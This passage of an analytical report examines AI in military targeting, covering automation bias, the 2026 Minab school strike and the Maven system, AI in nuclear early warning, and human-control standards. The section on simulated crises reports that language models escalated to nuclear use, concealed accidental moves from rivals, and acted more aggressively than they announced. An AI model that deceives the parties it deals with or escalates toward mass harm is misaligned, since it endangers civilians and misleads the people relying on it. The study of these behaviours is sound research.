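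The evidence is somewhat better for designs that make people verify an output. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues summarise a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti as finding that the most effective designs get users to question the output and check it independently. Explanations are less dependable because those that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. One reason may be that software can explain a wrong answer as easily as a right one. For example, it might highlight a long tube on the back of a truck, and the picture would look just as persuasive if the tube were a drainpipe.

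The Israeli study reported that explanations reduced aversion to machine advice and led to more thoughtful evaluation, but greater willingness to follow software is an improvement only when the software is right. A good test has to include wrong advice and measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right recommendations from 70 to 85 per cent, and of wrong ones from 30 to 50 per cent. If the software is right nine times in ten, then among 1,000 recommendations people will accept 135 more right ones and 20 more wrong ones. That would be worthwhile for forecasts of which trucks need repair, but for strikes it would mean 20 more attacks on the wrong target.

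## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Planners had targeted the site because American records still listed it as part of a naval base.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on officials who took part in the inquiry and on more than two dozen other people, all anonymous. Satellite images and missile fragments support parts of it, but most of what it reports about decisions inside US Central Command has no independent confirmation.

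### From naval compound to school

The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Just Security notes that those buildings are a lawful target. The school was inside the same compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. Satellite images described by Bloomberg show the walls and separate entrances complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school was not a secret either, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

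According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), the American record came from older Defense Intelligence Agency intelligence that still showed the building as part of the base. The agency's main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an automated replacement is years behind schedule and that Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing faults in 2020.

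In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. The Decoder adds that people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. According to The Decoder's headline, the analyst recorded that the site was a school, but the article's text and Bloomberg's mention only changes. The difference matters because an officer who read about new walls might have assumed that the Guards were rebuilding their base.

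The planners' imagery was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and the playground were already there. The age of the imagery would then explain less than it seems to, because someone could have seen the school in it, but only by checking whether the site was still a base.

### The rush to finish the list

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guards' navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was a high priority. Talks with Iran had just collapsed, leaving only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to a summary of the investigation in The New Indian Express.

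Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare target lists. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes, people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg.

The site then went through the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from first intelligence to launch. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all take part. Confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express. Agreement among many people is weak evidence that they checked the label, because they may all have relied on the same database entry.

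Reviewers might have re-examined the evidence behind the target at two points. The first is target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Albergotti describes a second review 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when a reviewer who notices something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether a reviewer asked for that comparison before the Minab strike.

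### The civilian-harm review that did not happen

Until recently, a third group would probably have looked at the site. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up staff to prevent such mistakes. According to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), the Pentagon published a plan in 2022, hired about 166 people and set up new institutions. One was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was to collect lessons from past incidents and share them across the forces.

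Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismantled most of this. Crootof writes that the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the posts and shut the institutions. Bloomberg's sources say he cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, which fits her figure of 166. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to exclude the team from planning and operations. Even a full team would have made no difference if nobody had consulted it. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so skipping this one broke no rule.

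Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that links the cuts and his removal of the most senior military lawyers to the strike, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. On 10 November Hegseth said he stood behind every operation against Iran and "would do it again tomorrow", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Hegseth Takes Responsibility for Operations Against Iran, Says He Would Repeat Them* (2026).

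### The impact and the death toll

The missiles struck at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to a provincial governor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It was a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week. A satellite image taken about 15 minutes before the strike shows no damage. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawks hit the building and its grounds. Weapons analysts identified the missile from fragments, and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* notes that Iran has no Tomahawks.

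Death tolls differ by source and date. In March, NPR reported at least 165 dead (*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, Michigan Public, 2026). Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175. In early April, Minab's prosecutor announced a lower final count of 156. According to DeCamp, that count consists of 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, also puts the toll at more than 150, according to Hindustan Times.

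The prosecutor's figure probably deserves more weight than the higher ones from March because it came later and lists the dead by group. But it still comes from an Iranian official, and Washington has confirmed no toll. In March the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News, in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, that only regime sources had given numbers. She also asked why local people spoke of 65 dead boys at a girls' school. The prosecutor's count suggests that the school taught both boys and girls. Independent work has since reduced the uncertainty. The monitoring group Airwars documented the names and ages of the dead, and an Associated Press reconstruction that drew on its work found that more than 100 schoolchildren were killed, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

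### What the inquiry found, as far as anyone outside knows

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and a preliminary review reached the same conclusion by early March. That month Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. President Trump, who had suggested that Iran was to blame, said as late as 14 July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

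The officials described an accumulation of small failures rather than a single disastrous decision. They named outdated intelligence, the compressed schedule, the cuts to civilian-harm staff and too much reliance on AI. They said some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

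Acting on this belief would be an error of omission, which the aircraft surveys could not measure. Staff apparently relied on the software for a job that, according to its maker, it did not have, so they took the absence of a warning to mean that it had checked and found no problem. The officials did not say how many people held this belief or whether any of them handled the Minab site, so its effect on this strike remains uncertain.

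The report has stayed secret. The inquiry was in its final stages in June, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. By October, Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the results would appear "when the time comes", according to *Хегсет* (2026), a dispatch from the Russian state agency РИА Новости. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian digest of reporting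 by The Atlantic, noted that officials had still not given the causes of the strike.

Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report. The House version sets a deadline of 30 days after the inquiry is complete. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon calls it unfinished.

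### People, data or dependence on the software

Journalists initially asked whether Claude, the language model inside Maven, had picked the school. American officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets and that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. A week later, Albergotti reached a similar conclusion based on accounts from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The compound was a fixed site, probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, and analysts had missed changes in the imagery or failed to record them. He argues that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because software can compare images and search the internet far faster than people.

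He is probably right about what software could do. But Maven was in use and, as far as anyone has reported, flagged no problem with the site, so AI's general potential is little defence of the system as Central Command had set it up. His sources also spoke in March, six months before officials from the inquiry named overreliance on AI as one of the causes.

Critics of the system accept that the original error was human. An essay republished by Palestina Komitee blames both the people who left a database out of date and those who built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal". Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, in which AI lets bad data do harm faster and on a larger scale. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also called targeting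 a neglected career and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

These explanations are largely compatible. The label had been wrong for about nine years before the war, and software did not cause the error. If Maven contributed, it did so by making a list of 1,000 targets manageable in days and leaving some staff believing that it had checked them. A list made by hand might have been shorter, but a Guards naval site was a high priority and could well have been on it too. The main open question is whether reviewers checked less because they were using Maven, and the inquiry's interviews should help to answer it.

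### Palantir's answer and the new checks

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting faults in the intelligence. It added that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

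Palantir's position on the data seems sound, but whether the software was at fault depends partly on what it displayed. If the screen showed that the label was a decade old, the reviewers ignored a warning. If the site looked like any freshly confirmed target, the design helped to hide the problem, even though Maven passed on the record unchanged. No public account describes the screen. Palantir has former senior officers working at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, and nobody has reported whether they knew what staff expected of it.

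After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The person did not say how many, how often the functions raise false alarms, or whether they would have flagged Minab.

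Whether Maven's new functions would have caught the error depends on which data they can reach. A check limited to the target database would have missed it, because the entry was wrong but consistent. Catching it would have required the 2019 note, the satellite images or a public map. The new functions also create a risk, because staff now have some reason to expect warnings from Maven and may treat a target without one as cleared.

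### Which safeguards could have stopped the strike

The table lists the main steps. "Established" means public physical evidence supports the point, and "reported" means it comes mainly from anonymous officials. Everything in the last column is inference.

| Step | What happened | Status | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and new entrances separated the school from the base | Established | An expiry date on the old label |
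| 2019 | An analyst's note did not reach the target database | Reported | A link between the two systems, and someone with a duty to act on the note |
| Late February 2026 | Maven recommended the site for the first day | Reported | An automatic check against newer images and public maps |
| Before approval | Reviewers remained confident in the label | Reported | Compulsory vetting that starts from the imagery |
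| Before approval | No civilian-harm specialist saw the site | Reported | A compulsory review |
| 28 February | Tomahawks hit the school during lessons | Established | An attack at night |

Linking the two systems, the most obvious repair, might not have been enough. People had reviewed the building several times and left the entry unchanged, so a note in the right place could also have gone unread. An expiry date would have been more reliable because it does not depend on an analyst noticing anything.

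Compulsory vetting would probably have worked if the reviewer had studied the images before seeing the label. The workload looks manageable. At 20 minutes a site, 1,000 sites would take about 333 hours, which 14 analysts could finish in three eight-hour days. The order to attack came too late for anyone to correct the list in February, but analysts could have done so at any time in the preceding years, since a naval compound does not move.

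The officials think it is unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site. There is a fair case that it would have, because these specialists map the civilians around a target. Even one who accepted the label on this building would have had reason to look for schools near the naval buildings next door. But time would have been short. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets over three days would have had less than 15 minutes for each, and the one person left at Central Command would have had less than 90 seconds.

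Attacking at night is the only measure in the table that could have saved the children without anyone discovering the mistake. Planners could have waited until after dark to strike fixed buildings close to a town, when few civilians would be in a building like this one. They would have had to weigh the delay against the purpose of the opening attack, which was to hit the Guards' navy before it could respond.

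## AI in strategic warning and in judging an adversary's intentions

A recent photograph could have exposed the mistake at Minab, because a playground is visible from above. Strategic warning is the effort to learn in time that another state is about to attack. It may start with a satellite image of 200 tanks near a border, but the image can't show whether a few leaders intend to send them across, and those leaders may not have decided yet.

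### Where AI enters, and what is confirmed

Missile warning requires less interpretation than judging force movements or an adversary's intentions. Satellites register the heat of a rocket engine, radars track the object as it rises, and software estimates where it will land. A trained model could help separate missiles from fires, sunlit clouds and space launches. For force movements, software can count the vehicles and trains in images of a region and flag an unusual number, but an exercise and an invasion can look alike until the last day. Analysts then write an estimate of what the adversary will probably do. A language model could search thousands of reports for them, summarise the results and draft the estimate that a president reads.

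The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command network, which carries warnings to the president and orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that some count 250 separate systems in the network. AI already operates in parts of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. The Federation counts early warning as part of the network but does not say that early warning uses AI.

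Other statements describe plans. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that updating the network would include AI and machine learning (Breaking Defense, 2024). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy that would link nuclear command to a wider network in which AI interprets incoming data.

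Armies already track force movements by using Maven and Delta to find and count equipment. Sean Batir has claimed that language models can help interpret an adversary's intentions, but he was describing what the models can do, which doesn't show that anyone relies on them for warning. No government appears to have said publicly that a language model drafts its estimates of whether a rival will attack.

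### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Consider an invented warning system. On any given day, the chance of an attack is one in a million. The system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm therefore means an attack with a probability of about 1 per cent:

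(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099

A low base rate causes this, as it did with the missile launchers earlier, but the effect here is extreme. Even a 100 per cent detection rate would leave the answer at about 1 per cent. Fewer false alarms would help more, and so would a change in the political situation.

| Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
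|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 91% |

The last row describes the original system during a crisis, when leaders put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000. The sensors have not changed, but an alarm is now probably real if the leaders are right. How likely an alarm is to be real therefore depends heavily on an estimate of the rival's intentions, which a language model may have helped to write. If that estimate relied on data from the same sensors, a single fault could raise the expectation of an attack and then appear to confirm it.

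Even a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack justifies alerting crews and checking other sensors. But a leader who launched missiles on that basis alone would be wrong 99 times in 100.

### Too few cases and no agreed answers

Nobody could establish from experience that a real system was as accurate as the hypothetical one. An operator would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that one occurs on no more than one day in 10,000. Confirming the system's detection rate would require it to detect about 3,000 attacks without a miss, but no nuclear power has ever fired a nuclear missile at another. Engineers can work with many real test firings and space launches, but for a full attack they need simulations, which contain only the forms of attack that their designers thought of.

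Conventional build-ups are more common, but the correct label for each one is hard to determine. If engineers label past build-ups "attack" or "no attack" according to what happened next, the labels record outcomes, while analysts want to know intentions. A leader may have intended to invade but called it off because the other side noticed and reinforced its border. That build-up would be labelled "no attack", and a model trained on it would learn to treat a correct warning as a mistake. Another leader may have meant only to bluff but ended up at war, and that build-up would be labelled "attack".

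Historians may get closer to an adversary's intention once archives open, but their answer can also change. In 1983 Soviet forces responded to a NATO exercise by flying extra intelligence missions and putting air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. An American intelligence estimate concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Engineers building a training set in 1985 would have labelled Soviet fears as a show, but access to the later review would have led them to label the same events as real alarm.

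### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, reported a Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Six minutes later, satellite data did not confirm any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, based on declassified records, reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had been about to telephone President Carter.

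The two accounts differ on the cause. The Archive blames routine testing of an overworked computer system, and the Union of Concerned Scientists blames a technician who mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a full-scale attack. In either case, the false data was inside the computer and no sensor had detected anything. The system automatically sent warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. If officers in all three countries had agreed that an attack was under way, their agreement would not have been further evidence of one, because they would have been relying on the same false data.

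The satellites were a useful check because a fault in NORAD's computer could not make them detect heat. In the invented example, if a second system with the same error rates, but which fails for unrelated reasons, also reports an attack, the probability of a real attack rises from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. If the second system reports nothing, the probability falls to about one in 100,000.

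This check needs time, and an alarm five weeks earlier might not have allowed enough. On 3 October an Air Force system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In November, it took six minutes for satellite data to show that the alarm was false, which would have been too long in October.

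On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the computer wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. He had no second sensor to settle the question in time, so he compared the alarm with what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably start. He later said that the satellites had shown only five missiles and that he expected a real first strike to involve far more.

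Petrov's decision to dismiss the alarm is weaker evidence of human skill than it seems, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, and on every other night so far. The case, which many people cite as proof that a human should stay in the process, is better evidence for a procedure that lets someone doubt an alarm before it reaches people with the power to launch. It also shows a risk in making software's reports more detailed and convincing, since Petrov would have found a false picture of 500 missiles much harder to dismiss.

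### How language models read a rival in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test language models as players in imaginary crises. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, models ran eight countries through a 14-day crisis and chose among 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all of them tended to escalate, with no predictable pattern. Those models are now old. The 2025 paper also notes that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to see the situation from the opponent's side, and a later experiment measured how well models do this.

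In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players first assessed the situation and forecast the rival's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice for that turn. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a hidden value between −95 and 1,000.

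The table compares the forecasts with what the rival did.

| Model | Average error, in points | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | Rival overestimated by 6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | Rival underestimated by 43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | Rival overestimated by 55 | 51% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate predictors, and counts a forecast within 50 points as exact. But his scale puts large-scale exercises at 40 and a full-scale conventional assault at 80. A model that predicted exercises when the rival actually launched an assault would therefore be scored as exact, although strategic warning exists largely to tell those two apart. Payne also doesn't compare the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last move, so it is hard to say how much insight the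 scores show.

The worst misreadings came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four against other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of those eight, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. The opponent's record no longer predicted its behavior well because its situation had changed, as often happens just before a war.

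Payne also built in accidents. The simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, and it notified only the player who had made the move. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models interpreted their rivals' accidents as deliberate, which may often have been reasonable, since most surprising moves were deliberate. More worryingly, no model ever told its rival that a move had been unintended, although the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1976 on a format for urgent messages about nuclear incidents.

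One scenario closely resembles strategic warning. Its instructions said that intelligence agencies had high confidence that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude noticed that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderate, "with significant gaps", and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4. The scenario apparently gave both players the same warning about each other, so each began with a confident report of a plan that the other had not made.

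At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. That figure reflects the rules as much as the models. The player who escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war at the same time, so a player could win with nuclear strikes that would ruin any real country. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. Some of his counts also disagree. In the text, opponents backed down after 18 per cent of nuclear strikes, but in the appendix the figure is 14 per cent (4 of 28).

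Language may matter too, and Payne ran every game in English. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested how the language a model reasons in affects what it recommends. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). That paper also cites earlier work in which rewording or rerunning a crisis prompt changed a model's decisions. These experiments concern what a model recommends, and its estimates of a rival may be steadier. An intelligence agency could check this with little effort by asking the same question many times, in several wordings and languages, and showing readers the spread of answers. A wide spread would be a reason to distrust the estimate, but a narrow one would show only that the model is consistent, since every answer comes from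 the same system.

### Deception and rival systems

An adversary that knows which signs a warning system tracks can manipulate them. An army might mass near a border every autumn for nine years and go home each time. Software that learns from those years will rate the tenth build-up as routine, and a human analyst may too. Something similar happened in Payne's games, where Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low. In the middle range of the escalation scale, which includes the first nuclear strikes, its actions were more aggressive than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. Its rivals could see its past announcements and actions but failed to adapt.

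The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that many experts, including former military officials, have warned that false data could "poison" nuclear decision systems and lead to hasty launches. An enemy planning a surprise attack might instead cause harmless alarms for months, until the operators turn down the system's sensitivity.

Two warning systems can also mislead each other without any deception. Suppose each side's software recommends raising readiness by a fraction *r* of any rise it detects on the other side. If the first side raises its readiness by one unit by accident, the second adds *r*, the first then adds *r*², and so on. The first side's total rise is

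1 ÷ (1 − *r*²)

With *r* at 0.5, the accident grows from one unit to about 1.3. At 0.9 it grows to about 5.3, and at 1 or above the rises never stop. Staff cannot find this problem by testing one system alone, because the result depends on both systems. Waiting an hour before acting on each recommendation does not change the total, but it gives a person time to telephone the other side.

The danger is greater if either side plans to launch before enemy missiles land, a posture known as launch on warning. Gebara (2026), in testimony to a House committee, described a Chinese shift towards this posture. If he is right, the accuracy of Chinese warning systems matters to Americans nearly as much as the accuracy of their own.

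### Whether better warning can calm a crisis

Schwartz and Horowitz describe how AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks in early warning by processing large amounts of data quickly. Fewer missed attacks would make a surprise first strike less likely to succeed, and so less tempting. Good surveillance can also reassure leaders. If software confirms each morning that a rival's missile units are still in their garrisons, leaders have less reason to act on a rumour.

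In the invented system, cutting false alarms tenfold would reduce them from about one every 27 years to one every 270, so most people who served in the warning centre would never see one. But ten out of eleven peacetime alarms would still be false. Automation bias is most dangerous in this setting, and it might make it hard for a crew that had never seen a false alarm to believe that one was false.

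The benefit also depends on how leaders use the improvement. If software cuts an analysis from five minutes to one, they gain four minutes to seek confirmation. But they could instead decide that such a fast and reliable system makes launch on warning safe, and lose that time again. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) weighs better warning against disinformation produced with AI, which could make it harder for governments to communicate in a crisis, and does not settle which effect is larger. AI that helps rule out false alarms seems easier to defend than AI that declares an attack, because a mistaken declaration can start a war. Software that rules out alarms can still leave a country exposed if it wrongly dismisses a real attack.

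### What pledges of human control cover

On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a broader policy of human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes both.

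The difference is the word "informing". Suppose a president has five minutes, a screen showing 200 incoming missiles, and a machine-written estimate that the rival has decided on war. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, and the American and Chinese pledge has been kept even if both the screen and the estimate were wrong. The French and British wording would also cover the steps that produced the warning and the estimate, although "involvement" could mean anything from checking the raw sensor data to forwarding a message.

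The narrow pledge still has value because it rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Governments may have a reason to want such a machine. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system can be more credible because humans have less control over it.

Resolution 80/23 demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It does not mention early warning, so whether it applies there depends on whether a state counts warning as part of those systems, as the Federation of American Scientists does. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Every other nuclear-armed state abstained, according to Mennesson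 and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). France and Britain opposed the resolution even though their own stated policy seems largely to meet its demand.

At a UN conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons included early-warning systems in their call for nuclear states to ensure human control. But none of the 75 has nuclear weapons, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

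In a short pledge on warning, each state could promise that a person will compare data from at least two independent kinds of sensor before telling a leader that an attack is confirmed. It would also promise to label any estimate drafted by AI and link it to its sources. Military planners could object that an attack might destroy one kind of sensor first, so the sensor rule would need an exception for sensors that have stopped working. Rivals could not verify compliance without access to secret systems, but each state would have its own reason to comply, because launching on a false alarm would probably bring retaliation.

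## What human review must contain to catch errors

Governments also point to a human decision when critics question the use of AI in conventional targeting. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in targeting. Much therefore depends on the person who approves the strike, who can protect civilians from the software's mistakes only by recognising them.

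### Two standards for human control

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The appropriate level can vary. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defences might make one judgement that covers an hour of automatic firing, while a strike in a city might require a judgement about each target. This flexibility suits armed forces with many kinds of weapon, but it leaves them to decide what is appropriate.

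Campaigners prefer the standard of "meaningful human control", which implies that a person must be able to change the outcome in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes more than a decade of research and advocacy on what happens when people lose such control over the use of force. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), someone who formally supervises a system may lack this control because they do not understand the system, cannot follow every step, react too slowly, or trust the machine too much. The campaigners' standard is harder to weaken than the Pentagon's, but governments have not agreed on what makes control meaningful.

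In practice the two standards are blurring. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports that diplomats now also speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The U.S. House's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Don Beyer and three colleagues, calls for "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", but a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) said it "ensures meaningful human control". The Senate's draft defence bill combines the Pentagon's phrase with a third one, "ultimate human responsibility", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

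U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines that third phrase as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the context in which a weapon operates, to supervise or stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law.

These phrases come from the debate about weapons that fire by themselves, and they fit poorly when a machine only advises. The Maven Smart System doesn't use force, so its users have nothing to stop. The Israeli officer who approved names from Lavender after about 20 seconds could have refused any of them, so in one sense he had full control. He also exercised some judgement by checking that the target was male. But he had no good way to tell if a name was wrong. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds the same gap in the Senate's bills on military AI. Nearly all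 of them require some form of human control, but they don't specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

### Five conditions a headquarters can check

Marijan calls for commanders and operators to have training, time, authority and institutional support. Her list, with independent evidence and a record of reasons added, can be turned into five conditions that a headquarters can measure.

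| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Minutes spent on each target, including in the busiest hour |
| Independent evidence | How often reviewers open a source that the recommendation did not rely on |
| Competence | The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | How often reviewers refuse, and how their careers fare afterwards |
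| A record of reasons | Whether an outsider can reconstruct the decision from the file |

The five conditions establish only whether reviewers had a fair chance to use their judgement. Wood and Rebera might object to a checklist, because they argue that good judgement comes from character and experience and cannot be reduced to rules. Software may correctly identify an enemy soldier, for example, but miss a moral reason not to attack him. That is a good argument against telling reviewers exactly how to decide, which the conditions don't do.

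### How much time reviewers have

If *N* reviewers each work *H* hours and share *R* recommendations, the average time for each is

minutes per recommendation = 60 × *N* × *H* ÷ *R*

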